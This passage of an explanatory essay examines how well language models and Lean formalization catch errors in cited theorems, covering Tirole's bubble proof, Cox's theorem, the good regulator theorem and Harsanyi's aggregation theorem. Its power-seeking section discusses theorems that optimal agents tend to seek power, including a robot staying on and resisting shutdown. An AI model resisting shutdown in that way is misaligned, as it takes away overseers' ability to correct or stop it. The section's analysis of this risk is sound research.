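Tirole's paper, which has more than 2,000 citations, studies bubbles, meaning asset prices above the value of future dividends. Proposition 1(c) gives conditions under which a bubble must exist. The proof first shows that without a bubble, the asset would eventually become negligible. It then concludes that the interest rate must approach the level it would have in an economy without the asset. Tirole's stability assumption guarantees this only if the economy is already close to that level. Otherwise, capital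 can shrink towards zero while the interest rate rises without limit. Ngoc-Sang Pham and Toda published a counterexample in May 2026, more than 40 years after the original paper, and restored the result under additional assumptions.

Every model initially accepted the faulty step. ChatGPT flagged a gap elsewhere in the proof but still rated the result correct. It agreed with Toda once he questioned the step, and after several more prompts it produced a complete counterexample that differed from the published one. Refine, a commercial service that charges $50 per paper, also missed the error at first and later sketched a counterexample. Claude could not construct a valid counterexample. Gemini defended the proof until Toda uploaded the published correction.

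ChatGPT did better with Kocherlakota's paper. The paper's proof assumed that a sequence that does not converge must keep taking steps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which keeps moving between −1 and 1 but in ever smaller steps. It also proved the proposition correctly, and Toda found its proof more elegant than the published correction.

Toda states in the abstract that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That is accurate for the Tirole test but too pessimistic about ChatGPT's answers on the other papers. However, corrections to those papers had been public for some time, so the model may have learned about the errors in training. Toda's question about Miao and Wang also explained the standard definition of a bubble, which made the problem easier to see. For Tirole's paper, Toda switched off ChatGPT's memory and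 web search, and the model missed the error even though a draft of the correction had been online since July 2025.

In all four cases, Toda asked about the result that contained the fault, so the models did not have to search the whole paper. Toda also included no correct papers, so the test does not measure how often the models report errors that don't exist. The results come from May and June 2026, and newer models may do better.

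A language model's endorsement is much weaker evidence than a Lean proof. Someone formalizing Tirole's argument in Lean would have had to prove that the interest rate approaches the expected level, and a plausible paragraph would not have been enough. A careless translation could still have added that claim as an assumption. The two methods work well together because a stuck Lean proof shows where to look for counterexamples, and a model can then search for them.

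### The cost

By June 5, 2026, Garg's project had used about 22.8 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These would have cost $16,416 at OpenAI's list prices. The project had finished 13 papers and had about five in progress, so this comes to roughly $900 to $1,300 per paper. Garg often used a faster mode that costs twice as much, so the full price would have been higher. About two-thirds of the $16,416 was for text the model had already processed and had to refer to again.

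Garg did not pay these prices, because OpenAI provided a $200-a-month subscription for free. One paper used a little less than a week's allowance on that subscription, which comes to about $50. The figures also leave out Garg's own time. The session logs from late April to early June contain more than 2,000 prompts, many of which just told the agent to keep going.

Bai and colleagues used about 111 million tokens per paper, less than a tenth of Garg's average. But they used a newer model, had already formalized much of the background theory, and excluded the final step of shortening the proofs from their figures. Still, the difference suggests that token use could fall quickly once a field has a good shared library.

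Checking the translations may become the larger expense. *Lean Pool* (Ilin 2026) describes an archive of Lean projects in which language models review new contributions. The median review cost 20 cents under an early version of the system and about $89 under a later one, although the later version had done only six reviews and the estimate ignores discounts for repeated text. Too little human review has been done to estimate its cost. Most economists cannot read Lean, and Garg admits to being unable to tell whether one of the library's definitions is right.

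### What authors owe their readers

Journals publish errata for mistakes that matter, and authors usually leave small ones uncorrected. This worked when people found small mistakes one at a time. Garg asks what should happen when software finds them in a large share of papers. If every missing condition required an erratum, nobody could keep up. But if authors say nothing, readers will not know about problems the authors have already found and fixed.

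One possible rule for deciding which errors need a correction is to consider what a reader might do with the printed result. A missing factor of 2 can mislead someone who uses the bound in a calculation, so it deserves a correction even though the main theorem still holds. The missing condition in the treatment-effects paper is more serious, because someone could apply the formula to data that satisfy every printed assumption and get twice the true effect. A note next to the formal proof is probably enough for the case of a seller whose reviews are always positive, or for a "minimum" that should be a "maximum".

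Both projects now produce such notes. For each paper, AppliedModelingLib has a memo listing changes to the source, additional assumptions and remaining gaps. *PaperFormalizer* gives the author a corrected paper and a copy with every change marked, and the author decides whether to publish them. These notes help only readers who know where to find them, because the journal's version stays the same.

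Deciding what to do about other people's papers is harder. Garg wonders whether to email the authors or simply post the validation report. An email lets them explain a convention that the agent misunderstood, which matters when a few percent of translations are wrong and almost no one has checked them. But authors also have an interest in minimizing the problem. Toda recounts that the *American Economic Review* rejected a comment on Miao and Wang's paper after the original authors recommended rejection and some referees called the issue semantic. Toda coauthored the comment and is not a neutral witness. A Lean file would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what "bubble" should mean.

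## Other theorems that alignment arguments cite, and how many needed repair

Writers on AI alignment also cite theorems that nobody seems to have formalized. People working by hand found that the usual claims about two of them were wrong. Cox's theorem is the standard proof that rational beliefs must follow the rules of probability, but most versions lack a condition that the proof needs. The good regulator theorem is true, but it proves much less than its title, which says that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

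### Cox's argument for probability

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common sense, without mentioning frequencies. Let Bel(V | U) be a number that measures how strongly someone believes V, given U. Cox made two requirements:

- *Negation*: the belief in "not V" depends only on the belief in V. For some function S, Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U)).
- *Conjunction*: the belief in "V and W" depends only on the belief in V and the belief in W once V is given. For some function F, Bel(V and W | U) = F(Bel(W | V and U), Bel(V | U)).

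Probabilities meet both requirements, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. For instance, the probability that Ann's train is late and she misses a meeting is the probability that the train is late times the probability that she misses the meeting if the train is late.

Cox concluded that any beliefs of this kind can be rescaled into probabilities. For example, someone who always reported the square of a probability would meet both requirements, and taking square roots would recover the probabilities.

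The two requirements alone are not enough. In 1990 Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described beliefs for which F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, and no rescaling turns these into probabilities. Cox excluded such cases by requiring F to be smooth (with a continuous second derivative).

The central step of the proof uses four nested events, each contained in the one before: U₁, U₂, U₃ and U₄. Let x = Bel(U₄ | U₃), y = Bel(U₃ | U₂) and z = Bel(U₂ | U₁). There are two ways to work out Bel(U₄ | U₁):

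1. Combine y and z to get Bel(U₃ | U₁), then bring in x. The result is F(x, F(y, z)).
2. Combine x and y to get Bel(U₄ | U₂), then bring in z. The result is F(F(x, y), z).

The two results must be equal, so F is associative, like multiplication. Cox showed that a smooth associative F must become multiplication when its inputs and output are suitably rescaled, and the rest of the proof builds on this.

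The proof needs the equation to hold for all numbers, but the argument establishes it only for values of x, y and z that some chain of nested events produces. A finite set of states produces only finitely many such triples.

### Halpern's twelve states

Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that this matters. His example has twelve states in four groups, with the three states in each group here called a, b and c. Beliefs are ratios of the states' weights, as in ordinary probability, except that given any event containing all of group 4, the weight of a in that group falls by a tiny amount δ and the weight of b rises by δ.

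| Group | Weights of a, b, c | Belief in a, given "a or b" | Belief in "a or b", given the group | Belief in a, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

(Halpern also multiplies the weights in groups 2, 3 and 4 by 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁸. These factors cancel within a group.)

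By the conjunction requirement, F must turn the two middle beliefs in each row into the last one. Therefore:

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

These would be equal if F were associative. If the beliefs were rescaled probabilities, F could be a rescaled version of multiplication, which is associative. The two values differ, so no rescaling can turn the beliefs into probabilities. Yet Halpern proved that a smooth, increasing F fits all the beliefs. Cox's argument does not apply because no chain of nested events in the example produces 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 together.

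The same twelve-state counterexample refutes three variants of Cox's theorem that AI researchers published in the 1980s, as well as a 1973 theorem by Terrence Fine about comparing conditional probabilities.

The beliefs in the example are still very close to probabilities, since δ can be arbitrarily small. Halpern conjectured that anything satisfying Cox's assumptions is close to a disguised probability. He also pointed out that using probability has many other justifications, one of which concerns betting. A bookmaker could exploit someone who bet at the odds in the last row, because (3 − δ)/19 is not 3/5 of 5/19. The betting argument would therefore show that an AI system with such beliefs is irrational, but Cox's theorem would not.

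### The density condition

Jeff Paris had already published a rigorous proof in 1994, with an extra assumption that he admitted was not very appealing. He assumed that for any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, some chain of nested events has beliefs x, y and z within that margin of the three numbers. The equation for F then holds at points arbitrarily close to every triple, and because F is continuous, it holds everywhere.

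No finite set of states can satisfy this condition. With a fair die, for example, every belief is a fraction with a denominator of at most 6, and no such fraction lies within 0.01 of 0.45.

Paul Snow replied to Halpern that Cox had noticed the problem. Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes at one point that F is associative for all numbers. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern conceded that his claim to the contrary was a "glaring inaccuracy", but argued that the assumption makes the theorem less convincing. Common sense may restrict how F treats numbers that represent beliefs someone could hold, but it gives no obvious reason to restrict how F treats other numbers. Associativity is also a strong assumption, since with smoothness it makes F equivalent to multiplication after a change of scale.

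Cox needed a further equation for S, again for all numbers:

y · S(x/y) = S(x) · S(S(y)/S(x))

It holds for S(x) = 1 − x, when both sides equal y − x, but Halpern found it hard to see it as a natural requirement. The only discussion of Cox's results he knew of that mentioned it was Paris's. Cox never listed his assumptions in one place, which helps explain why later authors left some of them out.

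Whether Cox's theorem was false therefore depends on the version. With every assumption Cox made along the way, the result holds even for finite sets. The version people usually quote, with the two requirements and a smooth F, is false as stated because it leaves out an assumption the result needs.

### Other repairs to Cox's theorem

One can also keep the density condition and enlarge the set of states, for example by adding an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. The drawback is that Ann would need beliefs about coins to have rational beliefs about trains.

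Halpern thought it more reasonable to require the same F in every situation a person might think about. Suppose the person with the twelve-state beliefs also considers a pack of 19 equally likely cards. Eleven are red, five of the red cards are hearts, and three of the hearts are court cards, which gives the missing triple, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The belief that a card is a court heart is 3/19, so F(3/5, 5/19) must be 3/19. This contradicts group 4, so a single pack of cards rules out this counterexample. To rule out all the others, F has to fit infinitely many situations, though each can be finite. Halpern suggested that E. T. Jaynes, whose book on probability gives Cox's theorem a central place, had something like this in mind.

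All these repairs require infinitely many possible degrees of belief, so they do not cover someone who distinguishes only "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

Van Horn (2017) replaced Cox's requirements with four others, each of which preserves some property of ordinary logic. They lead to probability on finite sets and also fix its values, so that the probability of a claim is the share of possible cases in which it is true. If Ann knows only that it will rain or snow, there are three possible cases (only rain, only snow, or both), and it rains in two of them, so the probability of rain is 2/3. In a LessWrong post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn wrote that the result strengthens the case for "strong Bayesianism". *The Cox Theorem*, another reply, starts from the plausible values of quantities instead of the credibility of statements, and says that this removes the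 problems behind Halpern's counterexample.

An assumption that Cox stated explicitly may matter more for arguments about AI. He assumed that every belief is a number, which implies that any two beliefs can be compared. Halpern calls this a strong assumption. Ann, for example, may be unable to say whether a train strike next May is more or less likely than a late frost. Cox's assumption corresponds to the assumption that preferences are complete, which Thornley questioned in the argument about expected utility.

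The short version of the theorem still appears in recent work. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) states that Cox proved probability to be the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, up to a constant exponent. It lists three assumptions: beliefs are real numbers, the system agrees with logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. Halpern's twelve-state counterexample appears to satisfy all three.

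### What Conant and Ashby proved

Cox's theorem needed an extra condition, whereas the problem with the good regulator theorem is its use of the word "model". In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote that the theorem requires anyone designing a regulator to build a model, and that the brain, as far as it regulates well, must learn by forming models of its environment. If that were right, a capable AI system would also have to contain a model of the world. A commenter on a later Alignment Forum post about the theorem complained that people had "confidently brandished" it to support claims about how to organize society or build an ethical superintelligence.

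In the theorem, a system is in a random state S. The regulator sees S and chooses an action R, possibly at random. Together S and R determine the outcome Z. The regulator does well if it minimizes the *entropy* of Z, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a heating and cooling system can keep a room comfortable in each case, but on cold days it turns the heating on with probability only 1/2. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and cold with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the system always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to 0. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through an abstract example with the same numbers.

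The theorem states that a regulator that minimizes entropy, and does not randomize unnecessarily, chooses its action as a function of the state. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator randomizes between actions with different outcomes. It could instead favour the outcome that is already more likely overall. The outcomes would become more predictable, so the original regulator did not minimize entropy.
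2. The regulator may still randomize between actions with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex and exclude it.

To keep the proof simple, they also assume that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption is unnecessary because neither step uses it.

### Why the theorem is weaker than its title

Any function from states to actions counts as a model here, including one that always gives the same action. A comment on the Alignment Forum suggests an example. Suppose a city's cleaning department can clear the streets of rubbish on most days, but on some days no action will clear them. The outcome is certain only if the department never cleans. The streets are then always full of rubbish and the entropy is 0, so a department that does nothing is a "good regulator" and a "model" of the city.

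The example also shows that low entropy doesn't mean a good result. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby never said it did, since they defined successful regulation as minimal entropy. That is true of the formal part of their paper, but the paper begins with examples about air traffic and a hunter shooting a pheasant, where some outcomes are plainly better than others.

The regulator in the theorem also sees the state of the system directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A device that just copied its input would count as a model. The title's "every" is also too strong. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that the theorem does not cover regulators that randomize without regulating any worse. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this in their comments on the proof.

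After surveying many possible definitions of "model", they also remarked that one could seemingly assert anything, including their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They believed their definition avoided this. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition does not, because it covers systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem therefore provides no evidence that agents need one.

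Researchers who study world models in AI have reached similar conclusions. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), the 1970 theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimizes entropy must have a deterministic policy. The paper offers a different theorem, under which agents that can pursue many goals must have learned to predict their environment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) judges the 1970 theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in practice. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim but also discusses the theorem's shortcomings.

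The proof of the good regulator theorem is sound, but its definition of "model" is loose, so the theorem does not show that a brain or a neural network contains a model of the world in the ordinary sense.

### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the original paper had perhaps the most misleading title and summary he had seen on any mathematics paper. The post repairs the theorem in stages.

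Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state S, and has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. If two observations give the same probabilities for S, a regulator without unnecessary variation acts the same way after both. It therefore behaves as if it worked out those probabilities and then discarded the observation. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved that it does, without assuming that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

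These results still describe only behaviour. A regulator could behave this way by following a long list of rules, without ever calculating a probability. To draw conclusions about what the regulator stores, Wentworth splits its information into two parts, X and Y. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M, and then sees Y before it acts.

For example, Ann reads several weather forecasts in the morning, writes herself a note and throws the forecasts away. In the afternoon a friend offers her a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, she only needs to write down whether rain is more likely than not. But if the friend might offer any odds, forecasts that justify different probabilities must lead to different notes, because some bet would be worth taking in one case and not in the other. The shortest adequate note therefore records only the probability of rain, without details such as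 which newspaper each forecast came from.

In general, the summary M must match the probabilities of S given X under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to remember some of the earlier part.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two observations justify different probabilities, at least one of these problems has different best answers.

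M is then a model in a meaningful sense, although the theorem does not specify how the regulator encodes it. One commenter hoped the result would show that neural networks trained on complex tasks build models of their environment. Wentworth replied that applying it to a particular network would require carefully identifying which part plays which role. Ordinary training also does not guarantee optimal decisions or the smallest possible memory, so the theorem would apply approximately at best.

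Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem differently. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting points, the agent and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Their result needs no further assumptions, but the model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. For example, a street-cleaning department that does nothing could be interpreted as believing that anything is possible.

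### Power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, which in an AI system could include resisting shutdown. They considered finite environments in which a reward function assigns a number to each state.

The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and then make either tea or coffee, and the three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six orders, so staying on is optimal in the other four. The same holds for any three different numbers. Staying on is therefore optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function, because it offers a copy of what switching off offers (one end state), plus another end state.

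The argument depends on the robot being able to choose between the end states. If the robot stayed on but a coin decided between tea and coffee, the argument would fail. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1, for instance, switching off would be better in two of the three possible arrangements, since it would earn 1 and the coin toss would earn an average of only 1/2.

The paper defines power roughly as how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each end state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the best of two is worth 2/3 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4. An appendix shows that an action leading to more power is not always optimal more often. In one example, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal less often than one that leads to 2/3.

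The theorems concern optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition, that changing an agent's goal redirects its choices. This condition covers any decisions that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that learned policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward function they were trained on. A system that merely learned habits that scored well in training might not meet this condition.

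"Most" here means most rearrangements of a reward function, but developers do not choose a rearrangement at random. A developer who wants the robot to switch off on request can pick one of the two orders in which "off" comes first.

The conclusion also depends on attaching rewards only to states. Suppose the robot can still press one of two useless buttons after switching off, and the reward may depend on which one it presses. There are then two possible histories whether the robot stays on or switches off, so counting them no longer favours staying on. None of this is a fault in the theorems, but anyone who applies them to a real system has to argue that their conditions hold.

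### Commitment between AI agents

Recent work in Lean shows how to state such conditions explicitly. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras studies AI agents that cannot inspect one another and might fail to cooperate even when cooperation is best for all of them. The setting is the *stag hunt*. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 4 if both hunt a stag, 0 for hunting a stag alone, and 3 for hunting a hare, whatever the other does. Both do best if they both hunt a stag, but each may choose the hare for fear that the other will.

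Ondras adds a binding mechanism that acts on each agent's attestation of whether it will cooperate. Suppose the mechanism has Ann and Bob hunt the stag if both attest cooperation, and hunt hares otherwise. Attesting cooperation then never hurts Ann, since she gets 4 if Bob does the same and 3 if he doesn't. The Lean proof covers any number of players. Both attesting defection is still an equilibrium in this example, but both players prefer the one in which they cooperate.

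The result depends on an *oracle*, a trusted component that accurately reports what the agents intend. If the oracle reported that Bob would hunt the stag and he went after a hare, Ann would get 0. An informal argument might leave this condition implicit, but in the Lean code it is a named requirement that anyone using the theorem has to satisfy.

*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which appears to describe the same code, explains two safeguards. An automatic test lists the axioms behind all 56 definitions and theorems, and stops the build if it finds any beyond Lean's standard ones. The code also includes one oracle that satisfies the trust requirement and one that does not, which shows that the requirement is neither impossible to meet nor automatically true. Lean's proof check would not have revealed either fault in Li's definition of aligned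 preferences.

Lean cannot establish that a real oracle is truthful. Ondras only sketches how secure hardware and digital credentials might provide one.

### Harsanyi and Savage

John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem concerns a group of people and an observer who judges what is good for the group. If the observer and every member of the group have preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the observer is indifferent whenever all the members are, then the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Pivato collects these conditions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

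The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the utility function of a friendly AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that anyone who wants to add a separate term for equality should probably drop the term rather than the axioms.

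Claude d'Aspremont and Philippe Mongin note that Harsanyi's proof implicitly assumed a structural condition, and that Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem holds without it.

The main dispute about Harsanyi's theorem is over what it means, which no formal proof would settle. Amartya Sen described Harsanyi's results as representation theorems with little ethical import. One difficulty is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the scale of a person's utility. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves the observer's preferences unchanged, so the weights alone don't show whether everyone counts equally. *The utilitarian relevance of the aggregation theorem* replies to Sen by starting from a separate utilitarian ranking of options without risk.

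In 1954 Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given. Halpern mentions that Savage justified one of his axioms by letting people also consider coin tosses, and adding coin tosses is also one of the repairs for Cox's theorem. The closest formal result to Savage's theorem seems to be a Lean proof by Li and colleagues of Peter Wakker's theorem on additive utility. They searched the main proof libraries and found no earlier formalization of it.

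### Ten theorems compared

The uses listed in the table below come from particular texts, except those for Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Savage's theorem, which are inferred from the theorems themselves.

| Theorem | Use in alignment | Machine-checked | Fault found | Did the statement survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | limits on merging many people's values into one ranking | yes | original statement false; gaps in later proofs | after a correction |
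| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | limits on learning from people who may misreport their preferences | yes | gaps in a textbook proof | yes |
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | predicting that capable AI systems maximize expected utility (the argument Thornley disputes); defining aligned preferences, in Li | yes | none in the theorem; some arguments drop completeness | yes |
| Savage | treating an AI system as having both beliefs and goals | none known | none known | yes |
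| Harsanyi | choosing a friendly AI's utility function, in the LessWrong post on CEV | none known | proof used an unstated condition | yes |
| Aumann | studying how hard it is for people and AI systems to agree, in Nayebi's work | yes | one step asserted without proof | yes |
| Cox | predicting that capable AI systems reason with probabilities (also in Thornley's account) | none known | hidden assumption | only with added conditions |
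| Good regulator | arguing that trained networks contain world models, in the comments on Wentworth's post | none known | loose definition of "model"; superfluous assumption | theorem yes, title no |
| Power-seeking | predicting that trained systems seek power, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* | none known | none known | yes |
| Stag hunt with attestations | helping AI agents cooperate, in Ondras | yes | none known | yes |

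Two of the ten theorems, Arrow's and Cox's, were false in a version people relied on. Three others (Gibbard–Satterthwaite, Harsanyi's and Aumann's) were true but had an incomplete proof in at least one well-known source. The good regulator theorem had a misleading title. The remaining four have no known fault in the theorem itself.

Five of the ten theorems have machine-checked proofs. Formalization revealed only gaps in proofs. People working by hand found both false statements, and they found Arrow's before proof assistants existed.

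Misapplied theorems are about as common in the table as false statements, and formalization reveals misapplications even less often. People have cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without assuming completeness, Cox's theorem without assuming density or a substitute, and the good regulator theorem for a kind of model it does not cover.

These counts are not a base rate, because the theorems in the table were chosen for being famous or because someone had written about a problem with them. A journal may publish a counterexample to Cox's theorem, but hardly anyone writes a paper to report that a proof is correct, so faults look more common than they are. Choosing famous theorems has the opposite effect, because thousands of people have read these proofs and had decades to correct them, while a lemma in a recent alignment paper may have had three readers. For Savage's theorem and the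 power-seeking theorems, "none known" may only mean that nobody has looked closely enough.

The counts also depend on which version of a theorem one examines. Yang, in *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, studied a theorem about actor-critic learning, a method in which one part of a system chooses actions and another evaluates them. Neuroscientists use this method to model how the brain learns from rewards. The theorem is false as commonly retold, without a condition that keeps the learning process within bounds. Yang checked a corrected version in Lean, where 12 theorems are complete and two still rely on stated axioms. This case counts as an error only if one counts the versions in use rather than the original theorems.

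To estimate how often cited theorems need repair, researchers would have to choose the theorems before knowing anything about their proofs, for example by taking every theorem cited in a fixed set of alignment papers. They would then have to formalize both the theorems and the arguments that cite them, and report all the results, including those that needed no repair.
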